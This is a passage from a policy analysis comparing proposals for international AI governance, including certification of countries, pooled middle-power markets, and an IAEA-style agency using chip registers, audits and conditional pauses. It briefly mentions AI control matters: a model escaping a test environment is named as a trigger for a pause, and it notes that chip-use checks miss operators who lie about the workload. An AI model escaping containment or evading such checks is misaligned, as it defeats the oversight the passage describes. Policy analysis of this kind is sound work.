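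A better test would compare European and American release dates for models launched after August 2025, separating models above the computing threshold from those below it. If only the models above the threshold arrived later in Europe, the safety duties would be a likely cause. Even then, a delay of a few weeks might be worth accepting if the company used the time to find and fix a dangerous fault.

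## Certifying countries instead of companies

The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, but it has few staff to inspect developers that mostly work on other continents. Alternatively, each government could supervise the developers on its own territory while an international body checks the governments. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call this jurisdictional certification. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify states whose regulators enforce them. Certified states would ban imports containing AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. The proposal does not cover systems that states build for their military or intelligence services.

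### From a regulator's failure to a lost market

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that a certified state might have to require. A developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, and would describe the data, hardware and training method to the regulator before training began. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. A data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would need one too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The example threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's and now looks very low, because a training run of that size costs less than $2 million.

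A hypothetical developer, Kestrel, is based in a country that has a certificate and good laws but an understaffed regulator. The regulator licenses Kestrel's new model without checking its safety tests. The IAIO's auditors look at results as well as laws, and find that the regulator has approved several models this way. The IAIO gives the country time to correct the problem and withdraws its certificate when the country fails to do so.

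Kestrel is affected only when other countries apply their own laws. Member states bar their businesses from buying Kestrel's model, and a foreign carmaker has to remove Kestrel's software from any car it wants to sell in a member state. If members also control exports, Kestrel can no longer import advanced chips for its next training run. Kestrel loses most of its foreign customers even though no foreign official has ever inspected it. Its competitors at home lose most of theirs too, including any that tested their models properly.

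This is unfair to the careful developers, but it gives them a strong reason to demand a better regulator. Kestrel could also move its training to a certified country, because the import rule depends on where a company trained its AI.

Trager and colleagues want the import ban to cover goods whose supply chains "embody" uncertified AI. A ban that broad would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell which model an engineer used to design a car's brakes. They point to certified timber, which auditors trace from the forest to the shop, but few manufacturers keep similar records of every AI tool their suppliers use. Banning only uncertified models and the services that run them would be more practical.

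Each member would also be tempted to leave enforcement to the others and keep buying cheap AI from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification, so a state that stopped would lose its certificate. They admit the arrangement could break down if a large market left.

Leaving inspections to national regulators also protects commercial secrets, because international officials would not need to see how a frontier model works. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though the country would still impose any penalties itself.

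### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues base the scheme on three international bodies that already check governments.

| | Civil aviation | Shipping | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
| What it audits | How a state supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic services | How a state applies the IMO's rules | A state's laws and how well they work in practice |
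| Who imposes the cost | Other countries' aviation regulators | Other countries' ports | Banks, investors and other governments |
| Cost of failing | Limits on the country's airlines | Delay, detention or refusal of its ships | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list |

Aviation has the most encouraging record. Trager and colleagues report that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of this, so we can't tell from these figures how much the audits contributed. The penalties more clearly influence governments. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United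 States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico had improved its supervision. An AI scheme could copy this milder penalty by blocking new models from a failing country while letting customers keep the ones they already used.

ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. This kind of help would matter in AI, where few countries have people who can test a frontier model.

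The record in shipping is more worrying. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country they have almost no connection to, often to save on taxes and wages or avoid strict rules. These registrations are known as flags of convenience, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage. A registry earns fees from each ship it attracts, so it has a reason to be lenient. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

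European governments responded by checking ships themselves. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum, they inspect foreign ships in their ports, detain dangerous ones, and inspect ships more often if their flag has a bad record. Flags of convenience survived, but some of the registries improved, and Liberia is now on the Paris group's "white list" of good performers. Certifying governments was evidently not enough, and importing countries also had to inspect the ships. For AI, importing countries would similarly test models before their release, even if the developer's country was certified.

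The FATF, which the G7 set up in 1989, shows how powerful a public list can be. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to the FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates, which joined the grey list in 2022, tightened its controls and left the list within two years.

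But a government can pass all the recommended laws while criminals continue to launder money. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know how far the FATF has reduced it. The IAIO would have the same difficulty knowing how far it had reduced the risk of rare disasters. Grey-listing also hurts honest businesses and families who depend on money from abroad, much as decertification would hurt Kestrel's careful competitors.

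### When the failing country is a powerful one

In 2016 the FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on a central requirement, that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. Yet the United States has never been on the grey list. This does not prove favouritism, because the procedure takes account of a country's overall performance and American enforcement was strong in other areas. But other governments would find it very hard to treat the world's main financial centre as a risky place to send money.

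The Boeing 737 MAX is a more direct warning. The FAA certified it after leaving much of the technical assessment to Boeing's own employees, and regulators around the world largely accepted the FAA's judgment. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The international system had judged American supervision to be good, and in general it was, but an audit of a whole country could still miss a regulator's failure with one product made by a national champion.

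A powerful state that certified its own AI developers would have similar conflicts of interest. Its officials might regard the companies as strategic assets, and the IAIO would depend on those officials for most of its evidence. The secrecy that keeps foreign governments from learning how a model works would also make it harder for them to notice a poor inspection. A government could even exempt a commercial project by calling it military. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds exemptions for defence or national security across its sample, so this kind of exemption would be easy to create and politically difficult to remove.

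Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those states might not join without the seats, but the seats would let them help judge themselves. The IAIO could reduce this conflict of interest by barring a state from voting on its own certificate and sending regulators from other member states to observe its inspections. Members could also keep the right to refuse a particular AI model, as China and the EU did with the 737 MAX.

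The United States is a more immediate problem because it does not license frontier developers. If the IAIO insisted on licences, it could not certify the United States, and its founding members would have to ban most of the frontier models that their own businesses use. If it accepted voluntary commitments, the certificate would mean little. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter article by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and draw in others through trade. That is plausible for most countries, but much less so for the United States, because the founding members need its products.

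### A pooled market of middle powers

Middle powers, countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China, could set conditions for the developer instead of for its government. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want such countries to combine their markets. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. A developer could sell there only if its models went through pre-deployment tests and independent audits. The governments would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a common plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

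An American or Chinese company could qualify even if its own government did nothing, so the pool would avoid the problem of certifying a superpower. But the pool's members would have to do the testing that Trager and colleagues wanted to leave to the developer's home country.

This idea has some political support. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and South Africa, signed a statement in September asking developers for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at the launch.

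France joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, with Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, but that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. One way would be to deny companies access to a pooled market. This would burden the companies that signed relatively little if they keep their promises anyway, and would put more pressure on Google and Meta, which did not sign.

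Holding the group together would be difficult. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* describes the middle powers as "a disparate bunch" and notes that Brazil, India and South Africa are not sure who appointed Canada to lead them. The article also gives an example of successful joint pressure. When President Trump threatened Greenland, European leaders prepared trade counter-measures, financial markets reacted badly, and he settled for a security pact.

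Britain would be especially useful to the pool. Its AI Security Institute already has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls Britain "noticeably absent" from the September statement but argues that it could lead on AI security.

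### When a company would comply

Whether a developer would accept the pool's conditions depends on what it would lose by refusing. Let *R* be the yearly revenue it would lose by leaving, after the costs of serving those customers. Let *C* be the yearly cost of tests and audits, and *D* the revenue it loses while it waits for approval. A company that cares only about money complies when

*R* > *C* + *D*.

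The figures below are hypothetical. Each country is worth $200 million a year to the developer, each separate set of tests and audits costs $250 million, and waiting costs a tenth of the revenue at stake.

| Hypothetical, $ million a year | One country alone | Ten countries, ten sets of tests | Ten countries, one shared set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake (*R*) | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Compliance (*C*) | 250 | 2,500 | 250 |
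| Delay (*D*) | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Gain from complying (*R* − *C* − *D*) | −70 | −700 | 1,550 |
| Result | Leaves | Leaves | Complies |

Adding countries to the pool does not help if each insists on its own tests, because the costs then grow as fast as the revenue. The pool's power comes from a shared test that every member accepts, so joint testing facilities are essential to LaForge and Orr's plan.

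The cost of delay depends on what "pre-deployment" means. In the table, the developer can sell its new model elsewhere while the pool tests it. Suppose instead that the pool requires testing before release anywhere in the world, and that the developer earns $20 billion a year outside the pool. If waiting costs it a tenth of that revenue too, *D* rises from $200 million to $2.2 billion and the company leaves. The stricter rule is better for safety, because an AI agent released in one country can attack computers in another. The pool could enforce it only if the tests were very quick or the pool's markets were much larger.

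### When a company threatens to leave

A developer might threaten to withdraw its service unless the pool drops the rule. Suppose the governments give in with probability *p*. If the developer really would leave when they refused, the threat has an expected value of $2 billion × *p*, compared with $1.55 billion from complying, so it is worth making only if *p* is above 77.5%. But if the developer can back down and comply without losing anything, the threat is worth making however small *p* is. Governments should therefore expect threats even from companies that intend to stay.

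Technology companies have done both. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021 because of a law that would have made it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amend the law. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed news from its platforms there in August 2023 and did not restore it when the government refused to back down. News brought Meta little revenue, so the result fits the inequality. A frontier developer would find it harder to give up a large part of its business.

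The governments also have to weigh the safety rule against the risk that the developer will withdraw. Suppose the rule is worth $4 billion a year to the pool, and losing the developer's service would cost its members $10 billion. They should keep the rule only if they think the chance of withdrawal is below 40%. If customers could switch to a similar model, the loss might fall to $2 billion, and the rule would be worth keeping even if the developer was certain to leave. The pool's bargaining power therefore depends on having a choice of suppliers. Brookings similarly recommends that middle powers aim for choice, bargaining power and "portability" instead of trying to match the United States or China.

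These calculations assume that the company decides for itself whether to withdraw, but its government could order it to do so, however much revenue it lost. The United States has already restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad. *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, a column by Gideon Rachman in Búsqueda, gives the limits on Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network as an example from outside AI. Canada's prime minister responded by promising to step up work on satellites that do not depend on the United States.

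For this reason, some advisers would give the middle powers different priorities. ECFR's *Capability club* recommends that they first secure guaranteed access to frontier models, which they need for economic growth and protection against cyberattacks. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges AI safety advocates to focus on these countries' national interests instead of global governance. A government that follows this advice will hesitate to exclude a developer whose model its cyber defenders want. It might also weaken a safety rule in exchange for a promise of access.

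Some middle powers could threaten in return to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, since American developers rely on supplies from Asia and Europe. Forethought discusses a deal in which allies would keep supplying chips and the United States would keep giving them access to frontier AI. For a much later stage, it also raises the idea of kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. The chip deal is far more realistic, but the countries that make the chips would lose a great deal of income if they cut off supplies, and they might not do so for the sake of Brazil or South Africa.

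### Protectionism, trade law and uncertified developers

Both schemes would give governments a pretext to keep out foreign competitors. A pool that included France and Canada, for instance, could set its computing threshold just above the largest models from Mistral and Cohere, so that those companies avoided the tests while their American and Chinese competitors had to pass them. Requiring developers to run their models in members' data centres would help local cloud companies without necessarily making the models safer. Members could respond to suspicions of protectionism by applying the same tests to their own companies, basing thresholds on dangerous capabilities and publishing their reasons for each refusal.

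World trade rules allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life and health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or "a disguised restriction on international trade". Trager and colleagues think the bans they propose would probably qualify if the bans reduced the risks. A trade panel would ask how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Rules based on an agreed international standard are easier to defend, and the IAIO could provide one. However, Trager and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether existing trade agreements cover AI.

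A dispute over shrimp is probably the closest precedent. In 1989 the US Congress banned shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted the law's aim but found that the United States was applying it unfairly, partly because American officials turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country. The United States then began to accept other countries' methods if they worked as well as its own, and the Appellate Body approved the revised policy in 2001.

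The same objection applies to banning Kestrel's competitors. A developer that has passed every relevant test could argue that its government's failings don't make its model more dangerous. The IAIO could answer this by letting a company in an uncertified country apply for direct inspection. This would make the scheme fairer and probably easier to defend in law, but would weaken the pressure on governments, because their best companies would no longer need those governments to improve. LaForge and Orr's version is less open to this objection because it tests the product itself.

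Governments could also rely on the exception for "essential security interests". Trager and colleagues emphasise the wording that lets a state take action "which it considers necessary", but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that this discretion is limited. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a state that loses a case can in practice avoid a final ruling by appealing. Members of the pool may therefore worry more about retaliatory tariffs than about a lawsuit.

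A start-up in a poor country without an AI regulator might not survive exclusion. The IAIO's monitoring service would help if it were cheap and had enough inspectors, and the pool could charge small developers less for its tests. Large developers in uncertified countries have more options. A Chinese company could publish its model's weights for anyone to download, or concentrate on selling to countries outside the scheme. If enough of those countries preferred cheap models to certified ones, the AI market would split in two, and the scheme would have little influence over safety in the part outside it.

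## A global agency with power to inspect or pause

A global agency would inspect AI developers directly, and under some proposals it could order a developer to stop training a model. Under jurisdictional certification, by contrast, each government inspects its own developers and an international body judges the governments. Most proposals for a global agency take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their example, because it checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons.

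OpenAI, whose models such an agency would inspect, called for an international body several times in 2026. Its statements differ a good deal on what powers the body should have.

### What OpenAI asked for

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues proposed the strongest version of the agency, an international authority over any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They wanted it to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed their models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that Altman said again at the 2026 summit that the world might need "something like an IAEA".

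In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a US-led body with China as a member. The Star's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026) reports that he suggested building it by linking CAISI with the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up to test models.

On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should ultimately help to coordinate the leading AI projects and make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The essay doesn't mention pausing, or specify who would order a slowdown or on what evidence. Anthropic had gone slightly further by asking for an option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI research, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files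 for IPO amid intensifying AI race*.

Nine days later, Altman proposed an international forum to leaders at the G7 summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports Lehane's hope that common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. Leaders from outside the US had reason to be interested because the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models the week before.

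Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He wanted it to set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). The forum's members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman thought it could guard against the commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

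These proposals combine three kinds of body with very different powers.

| Kind of body | Its main work | Existing example | Power over a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Governments compare risks and coordinate their policies | Financial Stability Board | None, unless members change their own laws |
| Standards body | Experts write technical specifications | The ISO/IEC committee on AI | None, unless a law or a customer requires the standard |
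| Regulator | Officials inspect companies and give orders | The EU's AI Office | Orders, fines and removal from the market |

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared Altman's idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, has no legal power over banks. OpenAI already takes part in the ISO/IEC committee, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Altman's forum would mostly do what the board and the committee do, but it could also penalize violations by withholding access to the technology. This would mainly affect countries and businesses that use frontier models, because a frontier developer that broke the rules would still have its own model.

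OpenAI was also reluctant to let an American regulator stop a release. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published six days before Altman and Pachocki's essay, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models but would not let it "approve or block deployments". Congress is unlikely to give a global agency more power over American companies than it gives its own agencies.

The company's position became firmer after the attack on Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised in September that OpenAI would support compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Compatible approaches are still much weaker than a single authority, because each country could apply the shared standard to its own developers as strictly or leniently as it liked.

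China's place in the plan is also unclear. In May, Lehane wanted China as a member, but after the G7 lunch he spoke of a forum for democratic countries, and in July he spoke of a global framework "grounded in a democratic vision for AI".

### How nuclear inspectors reach a private company

The IAEA began work in 1957, but most of its inspection powers come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the agency accepting safeguards on all their nuclear material.

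Japan, for example, has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Private power companies are not parties to it, but Japanese law requires them to keep records of their nuclear fuel, report any changes to the government and admit IAEA inspectors. The government sends the reports to the IAEA. Inspectors compare them with the company's records and with their own counts and measurements of the fuel, so missing fuel shows up as a discrepancy. They also use seals and cameras to detect any movement of fuel between visits.

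The inspectors' findings go to the agency's director general and then to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can demand a correction, cut off technical help and report the country to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December.

The IAEA cannot fine a Japanese power company or close its reactor, because only the Japanese authorities can do that. An AI agency that could order a developer to stop training would therefore have more power than the IAEA, which it was supposed to copy.

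The inspections have also failed in important cases. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but did not discover the extent of its secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though only in countries that accept it. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

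The treaty also lets the five countries that already had nuclear weapons choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspection. The United States and China are among the five, so an AI agency that copied this exemption would miss most of the world's frontier developers.

### Counting chips and counting models

Nuclear inspectors can detect the theft of plutonium by measuring what is missing from a store. An AI agency could not detect the theft of a model's weights this way, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The copy can then run anywhere with enough chips. The agency could still check how well a company protects its weights.

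Chips are much more like nuclear material, because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, reports that each type of specialised nuclear equipment under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single run could need tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

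It is harder to know what the chips are doing. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and weapons need far more enrichment than most reactors do. But different uses of a data centre look alike from outside. To tell them apart, an inspector would need records of the computing jobs, which may contain confidential information from thousands of customers unconnected to frontier AI.

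Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is secretly busy may answer too slowly. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, which protects customers' privacy. This could catch an operator who falsely claimed that its chips were idle, but it would be less useful against one who admitted the chips were busy and lied about the work.

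Critics of the analogy also say that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence, so an agency could begin with testing and take on more duties as the results came in. This is reasonable, but the agency would then be weakest in its early years. The IAEA did not agree on its standard inspection terms until the early 1970s, and AI developers release new models every few months.

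### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help members benefit from frontier AI. This help is modelled on the bargain behind the IAEA, which inspects countries and offers them help with civilian nuclear technology. Belfield also proposes a joint development project for the United States and its allies.

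The agency would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. Its first checks would be simple, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised. Remote monitoring of data centres would come later, followed by inspections. Inspectors could test a random selection of chips for tampering without looking at the models, which would help protect trade secrets.

A second arrangement, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless the agency found that the country met its standards. If a government in the Gulf let a local developer train a dangerous model without safety checks, the developer could keep its existing chips but would have trouble buying the next generation. Stockpiling would not help for long because chips soon become outdated. The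 government could restore its companies' access by correcting the problem.

To enforce the agreement, its members would need to know where the chips were. Belfield would give each chip an identity number and start a register with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last registered holder of a chip would be responsible if it went missing.

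Auditors could detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a country has registered 500,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 2%, to an undeclared site, where they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. If auditors ask to see 200 randomly chosen chips, the chance that all 200 are in place is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so they would almost certainly discover the diversion. The check works only if the chips were registered and the country cannot swap their identity numbers.

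A chip could also help prove its location. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a coded message within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. A slow answer could mean that someone has moved the chip or that the network is busy, but repeated slow answers would justify a visit.

The incentive works best on countries that import chips and have few frontier developers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It has much less effect on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design the leading chips, so other members could threaten the United States only by interrupting chip manufacturing in Asia or the supply of equipment from Europe. China has less to lose because American export controls have restricted its access to these chips since 2022, although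 the prospect of buying them again might attract it.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of spying. OpenAI's proposals have a similar difficulty, since in May the company wanted China in the new body and three weeks later it asked the US government to strengthen export controls. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but then it would have to treat the controls as something to bargain with instead of a permanent advantage.

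### A treaty with a conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a treaty of its own. If a developer used more than a set amount of computing power, auditors would examine its model, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged from their findings that the risks were unacceptable.

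The threshold would determine how many developers the treaty affected. The review lists proposals by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. At the chip prices used above for the EU's threshold, the cheapest training run each proposal would cover costs roughly the following.

| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | Approximate cost of computing |
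|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | $1,700 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | $170,000 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | $1.7 million |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | $17 million |

At the lowest threshold, a student with a research grant could need international approval. Auditing so many small projects would leave the agency less time for the dangerous ones. A higher threshold is more practical, but governments would have to revise it often as algorithms become more efficient. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review their proposed threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler, whom the review cites, suggest every couple of months. No treaty conference could work that fast, so governments would have to let technical staff change the threshold.

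Deciding whether to pause is harder still, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous in practice. For example, a model can answer biology questions well without being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon.

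The outcome of a case may therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the agency must show that a model is dangerous, it will rarely have enough evidence to stop it in time. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to prove that its model is safe, but with today's methods that requirement could stop nearly every frontier project. Suppose a month's pause costs a developer $2 billion and an accident would do $400 billion of damage. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point, but no existing test can measure such a small change in risk.

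A workable treaty would probably have to name specific events that justify a short pause, such as a model escaping from a test environment or a company refusing to admit inspectors. The agency could confirm that one of these events had happened without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. The agency would miss dangers that came without warning, but companies and governments would know in advance what would trigger a pause.

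### Who would control the agency

Companies have no votes on the IAEA's board. Altman's forum would include "others" besides governments and experts, and the chief executives who discussed it with the G7 would expect to be consulted. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society help set the standards, with governments overseeing the whole process. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, but the recommendation would reduce their influence. Companies could reasonably comment on draft standards, because they know which tests are practical, but they should not vote on whether to pause a particular model, since the other developers voting would be competitors of the one that made it.

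Companies could have much influence even without votes. A nuclear inspector can weigh fuel without the operator's help, but someone who tests an unreleased model needs the developer to provide access, computing power and often an explanation of the results. Public bodies also have little money. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American institute, CAISI, at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI's June plan would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware. Under that rule, a government could weaken the safety check by underfunding the institute, and a developer could weaken it by hiring away the institute's best people.

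A developer that received a pause order would want to challenge it in court. International organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, so the company would have to challenge the national measure that carried out the order. One European precedent is from 2008, when the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets. The UN Security Council had required the freeze, but the court annulled it because nobody had given him the evidence or a chance to respond. A developer could make the same complaint if the agency relied on secret test results.

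American courts might not enforce the order unless a US official had adopted it. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had made after the United States joined. It found that these were political commitments and not law that American courts could enforce, partly because it doubted whether Congress can give lawmaking power to an international body. Courts would be more likely to enforce a pause if the agency recommended it and the Commerce Secretary ordered it, as the FRONTIER Act would allow for imminent dangers. But the American government could then ignore the recommendation.

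A treaty could add its own appeal procedure, similar to the one for seabed mining disputes, which go to a dedicated chamber. As with an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the pause would take effect before the hearing. The agency would then have to justify each extension. Judges and lawyers with security clearance could examine test results too dangerous to make public.

Powerful countries could also block the agency through the Security Council, where the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto sanctions. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. If an AI agency reported an American or Chinese developer to the council, that company's government could stop the case there.

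The agency's board could decide by majority vote, as the IAEA's does. In a network of the 11 AI safety institutes that Belfield lists, six could then pause an American model even if the American institute disagreed. A unanimity rule would let the United States block any pause on its own companies' models. As a compromise, a government could refuse a pause if it published its reasons, and the other members could then keep the model out of their markets. The model might still be dangerous inside the United States, but the government would have been warned.

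### Access as a reward for following the rules

Altman's forum would make access to frontier models the reward for cooperation, whereas Belfield's agreement would use access to chips. A chipmaker usually has no reason to want its customers to fail, but an AI developer may compete with the businesses that build products on its models. If OpenAI could decide who had broken the forum's rules, it could cut off a start-up whose product was becoming too successful. To prevent this, governments would have to decide who had broken the rules, publish their reasons and let the start-up appeal.

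Like decertifying a country, the condition could also punish careful companies for their governments' decisions. Belfield recognises a similar problem with his chip agreement, which critics could compare to the unequal division between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Letting companies join on their own, as Altman's wording suggests, would help those whose governments stayed out.

Access to closed models is a strong reward only while they are much better than free, open ones. Lehane himself predicts in *The AI policy window is open* that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. The frontier will have advanced by then, but many businesses do not need the newest model and could accept exclusion without much loss. The forum would keep more influence over governments that want the most advanced models for cyber defence.

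The leading developers also have a financial interest in the rules. Semafor notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public while calling for a possible slowdown. Whether a pause protected their lead would depend on its design, as with a slowdown that competitors agreed among themselves. Lehane says the rules should not entrench established companies and should apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier, but the leaders could still influence where the threshold was set.

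Brookings would make the standards cover competition as well as safety. Companies that control models and computing power would have to give other developers fair access to them and accept audits of their conduct. This would make the forum less attractive to the companies that proposed it, but it would give the other members something in return for accepting rules those companies helped write.

### Where governments stand

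PYMNTS reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. This is encouraging for supporters, but endorsing an agency is much easier than funding it or letting its inspectors in.

Britain has the most detailed diplomatic plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in September that he would use the country's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement, and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told MPs that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

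IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: humans would stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage risks, and the technology would benefit the public. The British institute would publish proposed technical standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. None of the safeguards gives an international body the power to order a pause, although the standards could later help such a body decide when a pause was necessary.

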